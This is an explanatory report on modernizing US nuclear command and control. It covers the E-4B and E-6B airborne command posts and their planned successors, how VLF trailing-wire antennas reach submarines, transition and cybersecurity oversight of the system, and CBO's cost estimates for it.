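The E-4B, the flying command post for national leaders, also routinely follows the president on trips abroad, as Trevithick (2026) explains in *Why The E-4B Nightwatch Always Shadows Air Force One*. One followed President Trump to Asia in November 2026. With one aircraft on alert and another overseas, only two are left for training and repairs. A tornado once left the Air Force with a single active E-4B for months.

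The E-6B serves as both the TACAMO relay to submarines and STRATCOM's Looking Glass command post. For Looking Glass, it carries a battle staff who can also send orders to bombers and launch Minuteman III missiles.

The Navy flew TACAMO in modified C-130s until the first E-6 arrived in 1989. The Air Force flew Looking Glass in EC-135 jets and handed the mission to the Navy in 1998, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Air Force Moving to Take Navy's 'Looking Glass' Mission* (2026). The Navy is now returning to the C-130, and the Air Force is taking Looking Glass back.

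The aircraft's crew launches missiles through the Airborne Launch Control System, which sends commands by radio to the silos and bypasses the underground launch centers. In 2016 an E-6B crew tested the system by simulating a launch with missiles in their operational silos at Minot Air Force Base. An officer quoted by Air Force Global Strike Command called it an end-to-end test of control from the aircraft. In other tests, crews send the command to launch real, unarmed missiles, as UK Defence Journal's *U.S. command aircraft launches ballistic missile* describes.

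### How a wire reaches a submarine

An antenna much shorter than the wavelength radiates very poorly. Engineers measure this with "radiation resistance", which is about 197 × (*L*/*λ*)² ohms for a short wire of length *L* at wavelength *λ*. At 20 kilohertz, where *λ* is 15 kilometers, a 30-meter antenna along the fuselage would have a radiation resistance below a thousandth of an ohm, so nearly all the transmitter's power would turn into heat. A wire half a wavelength long has a radiation resistance of about 73 ohms and radiates most of the power it receives.

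The E-6B reels out a wire about five miles (eight kilometers) long, which is half a wavelength at around 19 kilohertz. It also has a second, shorter wire. The E-4B can also send orders to submarines, using a wire 15,000 feet (about 4.6 kilometers) long (Cenciotti, 2026, *Here's How The E-4B Nightwatch Talks To Submarines*). This wire is less than a third of a wavelength at 20 kilohertz, so it radiates less efficiently at that frequency.

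Much of the wire also has to hang close to vertical. Seawater conducts electricity, so it largely cancels a horizontal electric field near the surface. A vertical field can travel thousands of miles between the sea and the upper atmosphere. The crew therefore flies in tight circles with a drogue (a small cone that adds drag) on the end of the wire, and the wire sinks through the middle of the circle. At a given bank angle, the circle's radius grows with the square of the aircraft's speed, so flying 20 percent slower shrinks the radius by 36 percent.

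A 20-kilohertz signal keeps only about 0.4 percent of its strength 10 meters underwater. A submarine crew can stay deeper and still receive it by trailing an antenna nearer the surface.

### Turning airliners into E-4Cs

In April 2024 the Air Force chose Sierra Nevada Corporation to build the Survivable Airborne Operations Center, or E-4C. Losey (2024) reported in *Sierra Nevada gears up to build US Air Force 'doomsday' planes* that the contract was worth $13 billion and called for replacing the E-4B by July 2036. The company bought five 747-8 airliners from Korean Air, the oldest delivered to the airline in 2015.

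The Air Force had to look for used aircraft because Boeing stopped making 747s in 2022. General Stephen Davis, the head of Global Strike Command, said in an interview for TWZ's *New E-4C Doomsday Plane Could Take On Airborne ICBM Launcher Role* that the Air Force wants at least six E-4Cs and perhaps eight, so Sierra Nevada needs to find at least one more aircraft. A larger fleet would ease the aircraft shortage that E-4B crews face, but few suitable aircraft exist because Boeing built fewer than 50 passenger 747-8s.

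Sierra Nevada will install antennas, staff workstations, a galley for long flights and wiring. Lockheed Martin will harden the aircraft against radiation and electromagnetic pulses. An airliner's metal skin blocks much of a pulse, but energy can enter through windows, door seams, antennas and cables, so engineers have to shield or filter every opening and preserve that protection through decades of repairs and upgrades. The aircraft will be able to refuel in flight, which a standard 747-8 cannot do.

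An E-4C made its first test flight from Dayton, Ohio, on August 7, 2025, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *E-4 National Airborne Operations Center*, although the magazine has also reported that flight testing began that September. Flights were due to continue through 2026, before workers install the mission equipment, so they test the airframe more than the command post. The critical design review, which checks whether a design is complete enough to build, will start in fiscal 2027 and last through fiscal 2029, according to budget documents described in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Starting to Ramp Up Development of New NC3 Aircraft*. If the review lasts that long, the company will have less than seven years to finish, test and deliver the fleet by July 2036.

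The Air Force requested $2.2 billion for E-4C development in fiscal 2027 and plans to spend more than $10 billion over five years. But neither of GAO's last two annual weapon assessments has a separate entry for the program, so the series offers no recent independent check on the Air Force's schedule.

The Air Force is preparing to keep the E-4B useful for at least as long as the replacement plan requires. In June 2026 it awarded a contract worth up to $984 million for engineering, software and cybersecurity work on the aircraft's communications, Bennet (2026) reported in *Joint Venture to Continue Modernization of USAF E-4B*. The contract runs to June 2037, eleven months after the planned end of the replacement, so the Air Force could keep supporting some E-4Bs if the last E-4Cs arrived several months late. The end date does not mean the Air Force expects a delay, since the contract sets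 a ceiling on orders and the service committed only $24.9 million at the start. Three of the four E-4Bs entered service in the 1970s and would be around 60 years old in 2037.

### The Navy's return to the C-130

The Navy's new relay aircraft, the E-130J, is a C-130J-30 transport with four propeller engines. In December 2024 the Navy awarded Northrop Grumman a contract to develop it. NAVAIR, the Navy command that buys aircraft, valued the contract at about $3.5 billion. The company has to fit the aircraft with radios for almost every band from very low frequency to the protected satellite links, add encryption equipment and extra power and cooling, and harden it against electromagnetic pulse.

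The Navy plans to replace 16 E-6Bs with 31 E-130Js, six for development and 25 from production, according to an April 2026 Department of Defense acquisition report described in TWZ's *Navy 'Doomsday Plane' Fleet To Almost Double In Size With New E-130Js*. The production aircraft would cost an average of about $361 million each. With development included, the average for all 31 is $733 million, or about $22.7 billion in total. GAO could not publish the unit cost in its July 2026 assessment because the program office did not approve its release, but a total calculated from GAO's software spending figures is almost exactly the same.

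The C-130J can use short or rough runways that the E-6B cannot, so the planes could spread out over many more airfields and would be harder to destroy on the ground. Lockheed Martin still makes the aircraft, and the military already has mechanics, parts and trained crews for it. It also flies well at low speed, which should help with the tight circles that the wire requires.

But the C-130J is slower and smaller than the E-6B. At typical cruising speeds, it needs about 3.1 hours to reach a station 2,000 kilometers away, compared with about 2.4 hours for the E-6B, and the return trip also takes up more of each flight. Its maximum takeoff weight is roughly half the E-6B's, and an independent assessment warned in September 2024 that the mission equipment would have to be made lighter to fit the aircraft. The Navy signed the contract anyway, and by GAO's July 2026 report the contractors were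 modifying existing equipment to reduce its weight.

The Navy has delayed its decision to begin low-rate production by about a year. *Navy's New 'Doomsday Plane' Delayed* (Trevithick, 2026) gives the new date as April 2029. The April acquisition report nevertheless described the program as "on track" with its approved baseline. The two accounts may be compatible, because baselines usually allow some slippage before a program formally breaches them. In that case, "on track" is weak evidence that the Navy will meet its earlier dates.

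GAO has also warned that the aircraft may not meet its requirement for operational availability, meaning the share of time it is ready for its mission. The exact requirement is not public. If commanders needed 12 aircraft ready at all times, for example, a fleet ready 75 percent of the time would need 16 aircraft, while one ready 40 percent of the time would need 30. Buying more aircraft can make up for low availability, but the Navy has not explained publicly how it arrived at 31. The acquisition report lists availability as a risk, but the details are in a classified version.

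GAO wants the Navy to field a basic version of the aircraft quickly and improve it in steps, but Navy officials told GAO that they had set detailed requirements before development began and could not deliver anything that fell short of them. GAO argued in 2025 that this approach locks in old technology, according to TWZ's *Choice Of C-130 For New Navy 'Doomsday Plane' Questioned In Watchdog Report*.

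The Navy has a case for strict requirements, since an aircraft that cannot reliably reach submarines is not a useful first version. But the Navy could still add less important radios later, especially while E-6Bs remain in service. The program office told GAO that it was developing a basic version and allowing tradeoffs. That position is hard to defend, because the office gave GAO no supporting documents and GAO found evidence to the contrary in the program's papers.

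### Looking Glass without a successor

General Cotton said the E-130J would perform the "TACAMO mission only", according to the Congressional Research Service. That left no planned replacement for the E-6B as STRATCOM's airborne headquarters or as a means of launching missiles. In 2025 Cotton said a study of the options would help decide the future of this headquarters and launch mission.

On December 9, 2025, the Air Force invited companies to a January 29, 2026, industry day for a program called Looking Glass-Next, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force to Take Back on Looking Glass Mission for Nuclear C3*. The Air Force asked what they could offer as a complete system, including aircraft, mission equipment, training and ground support.

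Congress was already pressing for a plan through section 154 of the fiscal 2026 defense authorization act, which restricts part of the Air Force secretary's travel budget until the service reports on how it will acquire a successor, according to Breaking Defense. The law requires the Air Force to consider the C-130J-30, which the Navy chose, but not to buy it, according to Defense-Aerospace's *Congress Demands Answers on the Future of the Airborne Command Post*.

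Davis said in January 2026 that his command was still writing the requirements and that there was no decision on whether to buy a separate aircraft or add the mission to the E-4C. The fiscal 2027 budget request included $65 million for Looking Glass-Next, with $409.5 million projected for the following year. The Air Force expected to approve an acquisition strategy between July and September 2026. As of early December, it does not appear to have announced that strategy or named an aircraft.

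### The launch equipment changes programs

The Air Force began replacing the launch control equipment before the aircraft that carries it. In October 2017 it gave Lockheed Martin and Rockwell Collins three-year contracts, worth about $81 million each, to develop competing designs, according to the Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center's *AF awards contracts for next-generation ICBM airborne launch control system*. Defense News' *Lockheed, Rockwell get contracts to develop airborne C2 system for launching ICBMs* (2017) reported that the winning system would have worked with both Minuteman III and its successor and stayed in use until 2075. Lockheed Martin (2018) gave 2024 as the target for fielding it.

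The Air Force then dropped that plan, according to Aviation Week's *Airborne Launch System For GBSD Enters Development*. The work moved into the program for the new missile, now called Sentinel, under the name Secondary Launch Platform-Airborne. Collins Aerospace, which had absorbed Rockwell Collins, leads the work as a subcontractor to Northrop Grumman, according to ASDNews' *Collins Aerospace to Deliver Launch Platform for ICBM Modernization Program* (2020).

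Moving the work into Sentinel makes technical sense because the radio in the aircraft has to match the receiver at the silo, and one prime contractor is now responsible for both. This should avoid the kind of mismatch that AEHF had with its terminals.

But it also means that Sentinel's delays could delay the launch equipment. Collins also has to design equipment without knowing how much space, power and cooling will be available, because the Air Force has not chosen the aircraft. Until the last missile field has switched to Sentinel, airborne crews will need to reach both Sentinel and the missiles it replaces. Either the new equipment will have to work with both, or the military will have to keep flying the old equipment as well.

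### Should one aircraft do both jobs?

The Air Force and Navy once studied a joint replacement for their command aircraft, according to Defense Daily's *Air Force, Navy Exploring Joint Effort To Replace Command Aircraft*. Using one type for several missions saves money on development, training, spare parts and maintenance. It also lets a commander short of relay aircraft borrow one from the command post mission, but only if the two fleets carry the same equipment.

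The relay and launch missions have different requirements, however. A relay aircraft has to fly slow circles over or near the ocean while trailing a wire antenna. A launch aircraft has to be within radio range of missile fields in the northern Plains and Rockies. Launch commands travel by ultra high frequency radio, which needs a clear line of sight. The horizon is about 390 kilometers away from an altitude of 12 kilometers and about 320 kilometers away from eight, so the lower aircraft can reach about a third less territory. Altitude matters much less for the submarine relay because very low frequency signals follow the curve of the Earth.

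In wartime, one E-6B could not do both jobs well at the same time, so combining them saves fewer aircraft than it might seem. Combining them also means a single fault can ground the aircraft for both missions. With separate types, a crack found in the wings of every C-130J would stop the submarine relay but leave the missile launch crews flying. These are good reasons to split the missions, and they matter more for a nuclear backup system than for ordinary transport aircraft.

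The way the services split the missions is harder to defend, because the Navy chose its airframe and gave up Looking Glass before the Air Force had a funded plan to take it over. The Navy got a simpler aircraft, but the Air Force had to start its search years later with the same retirement date approaching.

The Air Force now has three main options. One is to put the Looking Glass mission on the E-4C, which will have room for a large staff, hardening, and secure communications. The budget documents describe the basic needs of the E-4C and Looking Glass-Next in nearly the same words. But six to eight aircraft would be a small fleet for two missions that each need aircraft available at all times, and the 747 is expensive to operate. The Air Force once tested launch control equipment on an E-4B but decided that using the type for Looking Glass would cost too much. Combining the missions would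 also put the national leaders' command post and STRATCOM's backup headquarters on the same type of aircraft, which would lose some of the protection of having both.

A C-130J version would be cheaper to operate and could use the Navy's work on antennas and hardening. It would probably face the same weight limits as the Navy's aircraft but would also have to carry a battle staff and launch equipment. Its lower altitude would also be a bigger drawback in this role than in the Navy's. A business jet could fly higher and faster but would have little room. TWZ adds that the Air Force could move part of the mission to satellites, though that would weaken the reason for having an aircraft, which is to provide a route that still works when other links fail.

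The public evidence does not clearly favor one of these aircraft, partly because the required crew size and number of aircraft on alert are not public. The Air Force still has reason to decide early, because adding the antennas, power and workstations the E-4C would need to launch missiles would be cheapest before Sierra Nevada settles the design. The design review starts in the fiscal year that began in October 2026.

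### Will the successors arrive in time?

The Navy is extending the E-6B's life to fiscal 2038. Admiral Bill Moran, then the Navy's second-ranking officer, noted that the aircraft would be 49 years old that year and said the extension could not be the final solution. The dates below come mainly from budget and acquisition documents, GAO and the Congressional Research Service.

| Mission | Present aircraft | Successor | Main public dates |
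|---|---|---|---|
| Command post for national leaders | Four E-4Bs, with a communications support contract to June 2037 | Six to eight E-4Cs | Design review in fiscal 2027–2029; replacement complete by July 2036 |
| Relay to submarines | 16 E-6Bs, with service life extended to fiscal 2038 | 31 E-130Js | Production decision in April 2029; operational testing no earlier than June 2033 |
| STRATCOM command post and missile launch | The same 16 E-6Bs | Not announced | Acquisition strategy due July–September 2026 |

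The Navy's schedule still has some room. If operational testing of the E-130J starts in June 2033, the Navy will have a little over five years before the E-6B reaches the end of its extended life. The date the E-130J will first be ready for use is classified, and the Navy could declare it ready before testing ends. But the Navy will need time to take delivery of enough aircraft and train crews, so another few years of delay would use up most of the margin.

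The schedule for replacing Looking Glass has much less slack. The Navy's plan allows eight and a half years from the E-130J's development contract to the start of operational testing. If the Air Force signed a similar contract at the end of 2028 and worked at the same pace, testing would start in mid-2037, about 15 months before the E-6B's planned end of service. A delay as long as the E-130J's so far would reduce that margin to about three months. The Air Force could move faster by choosing an aircraft that another program has already modified, but GAO's 12-year average for major programs is a reason not to count on it.

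Using the remaining E-6Bs only for Looking Glass as E-130Js take over the submarine relay could ease the strain. The best airframes would stay in service and the others would supply parts. However, the Navy plans to retire E-6Bs as E-130Js arrive, and it would have little reason to pay for an aging jet that served only an Air Force mission. Well before the Navy starts retiring the jets, the two services would need to agree on who will fund and maintain them.

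The Navy is still investing in the E-6B. It requested $163.7 million for fiscal 2026 to modify the fleet, according to HigherGov's *E-6 Series*, and in May 2026 it announced plans to add a new high frequency radio, according to Defence Blog's *U.S. Navy upgrades E-6B comms while its replacement takes shape*. The Navy had also planned to convert a retired British aircraft of the same family into a trainer to reduce wear on the operational jets. It abandoned that conversion and now trains pilots on a contractor's Boeing 737.

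Admiral Richard Correll, head of STRATCOM, told reporters in the summer of 2026 that he was fully confident the military could sustain its current aircraft until new ones arrived. When they asked for specifics on the two replacement programs, he referred them to the Navy and the Air Force, which control the budgets and contracts that the transition depends on.

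## Keeping the old system working and secure during replacement

Correll's confidence about the aircraft is part of a wider promise. In his October 2025 written answers to the Senate Armed Services Committee (*Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*), before he became head of STRATCOM, he said several times that there must be "no gaps in capabilities" while the military replaces its old nuclear systems. Some replacements are not due until the late 2030s, so avoiding gaps means maintaining equipment well past the age its designers expected.

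### Running two systems at once

The nuclear command system has to be ready to deliver an order at any moment, so old equipment must stay in service until technicians have installed and tested its replacement and crews have learned to use it. During the overlap, the military needs spare parts and trained people for both the old and new equipment.

Old and new parts also have to work with each other. If an order passes through five pieces of equipment, each with an old and a new version, 30 of the 32 possible combinations mix old and new. Planners can avoid most of these mixtures by replacing the equipment in a fixed sequence, but one late delivery disrupts that sequence. Engineers may then have to test and support a combination that nobody meant to use for long.

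Spare parts are a particular problem when a replacement is late. Suppose a fleet of old radios has two failures a year, and a manager buys 20 spares to last the ten years until the replacement is due. If failures rise by 10 percent a year as the radios age, the spares will run out in the eighth year. If the replacement is also five years late, the manager will need about 64 spares in total, and the manufacturer may have stopped making them.

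The best-documented changeover is from the Minuteman III missile to Sentinel. It also affects the command system, which shares launch control centers and their cables with the missile system. According to GAO's *ICBM Modernization* (2025), the Air Force may have to operate Minuteman III for another 25 years, and has never undertaken a more complex transition. Defense One (2025) reported that program officials expect to keep flight-testing the missile through 2045, and each test uses up hardware from a limited stock. Sentinel's delays are also worsening shortages of maintainers and security personnel.

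GAO's main criticism was that the Air Force had no risk management plan for anticipating, analyzing and solving problems during the transition. Air Force Times (2026) reported in February that the plan was still missing. The Air Force had an overall transition strategy, and officials told GAO that they were working to prevent gaps. They may well be, but without a written plan others can't easily check which risks they have considered.

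### Short-term repairs and long-term needs

Eight years earlier, GAO had found a similar weakness in how the Air Force managed its command equipment. GAO's *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2017) summarized classified briefings its auditors gave congressional staff in May and June that year. The auditors reviewed Air Force assessments and plans and interviewed officials at Global Strike Command and the Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center.

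Air Force officials said the service understood the short-term needs of its 62 component systems but had lacked the resources to study the long-term ones. The new oversight organization was still adding staff and had concentrated mainly on keeping current systems running. That was a reasonable place to start, since broken equipment needs immediate repair. But managers cannot learn from repair records which supplier will close in eight years, or whether the replacement system will be ready by then. They need to study both questions while they can still buy more spares.

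The officials had little reason to invent this shortcoming, but the public summary does not include a measure of how serious it was.

GAO also reviewed eight programs that were buying new equipment. All had made progress, but four had schedules so tight that any problem in development, production or installation could delay them. Two more planned to start development without a standard engineering review that checks whether the requirements are feasible and affordable. Officials said they would review their plans and adjust them as appropriate. Whenever a replacement is late, the old equipment has to last longer.

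The Department of Defense had no formal comments, and GAO made no recommendations for it to accept or reject. News coverage was fairly positive. Defense News (2017) wrote that GAO mostly credited the Air Force with reviving and repairing the system, and that the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff had called command and control his "No. 1 priority" in nuclear modernization.

The audit also helps clarify the claim that the Air Force has 70 percent of the department's NC3 systems. GAO wrote that the service funds about 70 percent of them, and Defense News described the figure as a share of funding, which may differ from the service's share of the number of systems.

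### What has changed since 2017

By 2020 the department was still struggling to track its own repairs to the system. Its secret 2015 review of NC3 produced 13 recommendations. Six were still open when GAO published *Defense Nuclear Enterprise* (2020), and the department's tracking information was often out of date or incomplete. Many of the recommendations had no "outcome metric", a measure of whether finishing a task had solved the underlying problem. If parts were short, for example, the task might be to buy spares, and the outcome metric might be the number of days equipment was out of service.

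The department agreed to require current and complete information. One senior official objected to updating every entry for a separate set of 2014 reviews of the nuclear forces, because many of those recommendations were minor and staff time was limited. That objection is reasonable for a list of 247 items but much weaker for a list of 13.

The same audit found that the E-4B and E-6B were past their original design lives, short of parts and hard to manage because the fleets are small. The Air Force's new support contract for the E-4B's communications, which runs to 2037, is at least one sign of longer-term planning.

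The 2018 decision to put STRATCOM's commander in charge of NC3 requirements should help too. Correll wrote that if STRATCOM and a service disagree about a system, the dispute can go through the oversight council to the deputy secretary of defense for a decision. The yearly budget assessment that Congress ordered covers sustaining NC3 as well as modernizing it.

These changes make someone responsible for studying long-term needs, but they do not show how well that person's staff can do it. Correll also wrote that the NC3 Enterprise Center had recently "streamlined" its organization and would re-evaluate the effects within two years. He did not give staff numbers, so it is unclear whether the center now has more or fewer people studying those needs.

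### Digital equipment is easier to repair and harder to isolate

Modern digital equipment would ease many of these maintenance problems. Technicians can replace a standard circuit card instead of repairing an old one under a microscope. The equipment can record its own faults, and programmers can add functions without new hardware. One digital radio may also replace several older ones.

The connections that let a technician check a radio from another base also need defending, because an intruder who gets onto the same network may be able to reach the radio too. Commercial equipment contains chips and code from many suppliers, some of which may have no direct contract with the department.

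Software updates are also harder to manage in a system that cannot stop. Before a command post restarts its computers, another post or machine has to take over. Engineers also have to test each update with every combination of old and new equipment in use. Long testing leaves known flaws unfixed, but a rushed update may break a communications link.

Running old and new equipment side by side has a security benefit, because an attack written for modern software is unlikely to work on a machine from the 1970s. An old link can therefore be a useful backup while engineers find the faults in a new one. That protection ends when the department retires the last old link, unless it buys replacements whose designs differ from one another.

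Defenders also need to know which systems they have to protect. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* says the Air Force owns over 100 NC3 systems, compared with the 62 that GAO reported in 2017. It adds that even thorough descriptions of NC3 leave out a "staggering number" of outside networks and sensors. HSToday's *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity* reports that the National Nuclear Security Administration, which is responsible for the warheads, was also still trying to list the systems that might be vulnerable while its contractors added more digital parts to weapons and factories.

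The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* also warns that if nuclear and conventional systems are connected, someone could cause an accidental nuclear launch by misconfiguring software meant mainly for conventional operations. Such an error would have to get past authentication codes and crews who must act together, so a lost or delayed message seems much more likely than a launch. But a lost message would still break the "always" half of the always/never rule.

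### Who checks the system's cyber defenses?

Congress has ordered several overlapping checks. The dates in the table come mainly from Title 10, the part of the U.S. Code on the armed forces.

| Check | Who carries it out | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber resilience assessment | Commanders of STRATCOM and Cyber Command | At least yearly, until the end of 2032 |
| Cyber defense team | Senior officers from the services and several defense agencies and commands | Until October 31, 2028, unless the secretary of defense extends it |
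| Report on STRATCOM's deterrence exercise | STRATCOM commander | After each annual exercise, fiscal 2022–2032 |

Each year, under 10 U.S.C. § 499, the two commanders must judge whether the system could "operate through" a cyberattack by Russia, China or another adversary. The system must keep delivering warnings and orders during the attack, so keeping most intruders out is not enough.

The findings are not public. In a January 2021 law, Congress gave the secretary of defense until that October to submit a plan, with a schedule and resources, for carrying out the first assessment's recommendations. The secretary also had to decide who would defend the system, what tools they would use and who would oversee them.

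In section 1512 of the fiscal 2024 defense authorization act, Congress created the cyber defense team and gave its leader a year to develop a "threat-driven cyber defense construct", with plans and milestones. The construct must include "zero trust", in which a network checks each user and device before granting access, even if they are already inside. It must also use detailed records from individual computers and network traffic, which analysts (perhaps with help from AI) can search for signs of intrusion, and include tools for investigating and fixing problems quickly.

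Zero trust has to be adapted for nuclear command. A control that rejects every unrecognized device makes a false order less likely to get through, but it could also block a real order if a technician has just replaced a radio and not registered it. A device that needs permission from a central computer may also be unable to reach it after an attack. Engineers have to decide in advance what each device should do in those cases. Some of the oldest equipment cannot run modern security software, so defenders have to monitor its connections to other equipment.

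The team and the yearly assessments are both due to end too early. The team is due to disband in 2028, before most of the major new equipment enters service. The assessments are due to end about six months before the Navy's new relay aircraft starts operational testing, and well before the last E-4C arrives. The secretary can extend the team's term, but Congress would have to extend the assessments.

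A separate cybersecurity program partly fills the gap. The law that Counsel Stack reproduces directs officials to include all the systems that make up the "nuclear deterrence and strike" mission, even those still in development. If a flaw is found during development, engineers can still change the design cheaply.

The exercise reports also cover whether people can use the system under pressure. STRATCOM's commander must report any deficiencies that an exercise revealed in NC3 or in how senior leaders make decisions. The secretary must send Congress an unedited copy of the report within 60 days of the exercise. The law also requires the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the under secretary for policy to take part, and a briefing for the president at least once every four years.

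Correll, then STRATCOM's deputy commander, wrote that confidence in the system remained high and that the department had made "tremendous strides" in its cybersecurity over two years, partly thanks to dedicated funding from Congress. He added that cybersecurity "cannot be an afterthought" in the new systems. He was well placed to know, but he was describing his own command's work and gave no figures that outsiders could check.

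### The Failsafe review

In the fiscal 2022 defense authorization act, Congress also ordered an independent review of the safety, security and reliability of nuclear weapons, NC3 and the warning system. This "Failsafe" review was meant to prevent cyberattacks and other problems from leading to unauthorized or inadvertent nuclear use, according to the Congressional Research Service. It was also meant to address the danger of mistaken use after a false warning, according to *The Fail-Safe Review*, a fact sheet from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that campaigned for the review.

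Congress told the department to model the review on one completed in 1992 by a committee under Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations. *Avoiding Nuclear War Through Nuclear Failsafe* (Andreasen, 2024) credits that committee with more than 50 steps to prevent unauthorized, accidental or mistaken use. The committee heard from outside experts, had teams challenge its conclusions and considered dissenting views.

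Andreasen, a former National Security Council official, wrote in September 2024 that the new review's results were due that fall. NTI's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews* reports that the review ended in 2024 and that Congress received a briefing. The government does not appear to have published the findings, the recommendations or a list of those it has carried out.

The earlier review suggests that outsiders may have to wait decades for details, since large parts of it are still classified, according to NTI's *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026). There is good evidence that the Navy acted on one of its ideas by adding coded control devices to its missile submarines by 1996 or 1997. At least one public statement also indicates that the department clarified some procedures for emergency action messages. Otherwise, NTI found little public information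 about what the committee recommended for nuclear command and control, or what resulted.

The department has good reason to keep the details secret, since a list of weaknesses would help an attacker. But it could publish the number of Failsafe recommendations and how many it has completed. GAO published those figures for the secret 2015 review of NC3 without revealing the recommendations themselves. The figures would show whether work on the Failsafe recommendations had stalled, though they would not prove that the system was safe.

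### The Inspector General's audit

The Defense Department's Office of Inspector General has begun a narrower audit. Its *Project Announcement* (2026), dated January 12, gives the objective as assessing "the effectiveness of the DoD's actions to mitigate cybersecurity risks" for high-risk NC3 systems. Because the audit concerns effectiveness, the department should have to show more than written plans. The announcement does not identify the systems, and it allows the auditors to change the objective during the audit.

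As of early December 2026, the Inspector General does not appear to have published a result. The public may never see much of it, since in March 2026 the DoD Office of Inspector General (2026) listed two other cybersecurity audits as classified, with no redacted version available.

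## Estimating what modernization costs

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO, 2025), which estimates costs for Congress, calculates that current plans for US nuclear forces would cost $946 billion from fiscal 2025 through fiscal 2034. That includes $154 billion for command, control, communications and early warning, of which $79 billion is for modernization. The estimate, published in April 2025, uses budget plans from March 2024. The law requires CBO to update it every two years, so the next edition is due in 2027.

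### How CBO builds a ten-year estimate

CBO's analysts start with the budget requests of the Department of Defense and the Department of Energy, which makes the warheads. They identify the budget lines for nuclear forces and use the departments' planned amounts for the first five years. For the next five, they rely on each program's long-range plans. If the Department of Defense has published a total cost for a program, they make the later years consistent with it. For example, a hypothetical $12 billion program that has spent $2 billion and plans to spend another $6 billion by 2029 would have $4 billion left for later years.

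The analysts mostly assume that operations and staffing stay at their 2029 levels and that their costs rise slightly faster than inflation. All figures are in nominal dollars, so they include expected inflation.

This method extends the departments' plans without checking their cost estimates. If the Navy has underestimated the cost of an aircraft, CBO's figure for that aircraft is also too low. CBO adds a separate allowance for overruns to the nuclear total, but not to individual categories such as NC3.

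CBO counts only costs it can tie directly to the nuclear mission. It leaves out general overhead, the cleanup of old weapons plants, arms control and missile defense. If a system has two missions, CBO sometimes counts only part of its cost. It includes a quarter of the cost of B-52 and B-21 bombers, and half the cost of low-orbit warning satellites because missile defenses also use them.

### What the $154 billion pays for

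Early warning accounts for $78 billion, just over half of the category. Communications accounts for $41 billion and command and control for $35 billion. In 2025 alone the category came to $14.1 billion.

CBO assigns the remaining $75 billion to operation and sustainment, which covers every command and warning cost that it does not count as modernization. CBO uses "sustainment" to mean minor upgrades to existing systems, such as changes that let an old radio work with a new satellite. Some of the $75 billion therefore buys new equipment, and the division between the two categories is partly a matter of judgment.

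This distinction is easy to miss. The Cipher Brief's *Inside the Pentagon's High-Stakes Nuclear Overhaul*, for example, gives $154 billion as the cost of replacing the old system, nearly double CBO's figure for modernization.

On the other hand, the $79 billion leaves out some new command equipment. The Sentinel program is paying for new cables, rebuilt launch control centers and equipment that lets crews in aircraft launch the missiles, and CBO counts Sentinel under land-based missiles. CBO's estimate for that category is probably too low. In July 2024 the Department of Defense raised its estimate for the whole Sentinel program to $141 billion in 2020 dollars, $34 billion more than the figure CBO used. The department traced most of the recent increase to the silos, the launch control centers and the changeover from Minuteman III. CBO could not tell how much of the extra $34 billion would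 fall before 2035, so it left it out.

### Why the estimate keeps rising

The table shows four of CBO's seven editions. Its last column leaves out the allowance for overruns, which CBO does not divide among categories.

| Years covered | Published | Command, control, communications and early warning | All nuclear forces | Category's share of budgeted costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014–2023 | 2013 | $56 billion | $355 billion | 19% |
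| 2017–2026 | 2017 | $58 billion | $400 billion | 17% |
| 2023–2032 | 2023 | $117 billion | $756 billion | 18% |
| 2025–2034 | 2025 | $154 billion | $946 billion | 19% |

The first row comes from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) report *Projected Costs of U.S. Nuclear Forces, 2014 to 2023* (2013). The summary of the 2023 edition (CBO, 2023) combines NC3 modernization with spending on weapons laboratories, so the $117 billion here is the 2025 figure minus the $37 billion increase that CBO reported.

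Spending on NC3 has nearly tripled since 2013, but its share of the nuclear budget has hardly changed because spending on the submarines, missiles, bombers and warheads has grown about as fast.

Part of each increase comes from the ten-year window, which drops two early years and adds two later ones in every edition. Programs usually cost more per year once they move from design to production, and prices are higher in later years, so the total can rise even if no plan has changed.

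CBO separates these effects by comparing only the years that two editions share. Between the 2023 and 2025 editions, projected NC3 costs for 2025 to 2032 rose by $29 billion, or 31 percent, because of changed plans and higher costs. That is nearly four-fifths of the total $37 billion increase, and the moving window accounts for the other $8 billion. For nuclear forces as a whole, changed plans and higher costs made up only 59 percent of the increase in budgeted amounts, so the window accounts for a smaller share of the increase in NC3.

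CBO does not say how much of that $8 billion is inflation. Across all nuclear forces, inflation made up about $27 billion of the $65 billion that came from the moving window. If the same proportion held for NC3, inflation would account for about $3 billion and more advanced programs for about $5 billion.

CBO gives two reasons for the increase in this category. Some programs are ramping up, including the successors to the E-4B, the E-6B and the AEHF satellites. For others, mainly the warning satellites in low and medium orbit, the Space Force has settled more of its plans, so part of the increase is a cost that was always likely but that nobody had yet budgeted for. Six years earlier, CBO's *Projected Costs of U.S. Nuclear Forces, 2019 to 2028* similarly listed "more concrete plans for nuclear command-and-control systems" among the main causes of that edition's increase.

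The first and latest editions cover no years in common, so CBO's method cannot explain the whole rise since 2013. As a rough estimate, if prices rose by 2.5 percent a year over the 11 years between the two windows, $56 billion would become about $73 billion, and inflation would explain less than a fifth of the $98 billion increase. Most of the rest probably comes from replacement programs, since most of the major nuclear modernization programs were still being planned in 2014.

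### Allowing for overruns

The $154 billion assumes that every program stays on budget. CBO adds $129 billion to the nuclear total in case costs grow as they have in similar programs, including $78 billion for the Department of Defense and $51 billion for the Department of Energy. It estimates the Department of Defense's cost growth separately for personnel, operations, procurement, and research and development, but not for each program, so there is no official figure for cost growth in NC3.

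The $78 billion is 13.6 percent of the $572 billion that CBO expects the Department of Defense to budget for nuclear forces. As an illustration, the same rate would add about $21 billion to the NC3 category, for a total of $175 billion. If modernization programs caused all of the department's overruns, the rate for those programs would be about 22 percent, and NC3 would need about $18 billion more instead of $21 billion.

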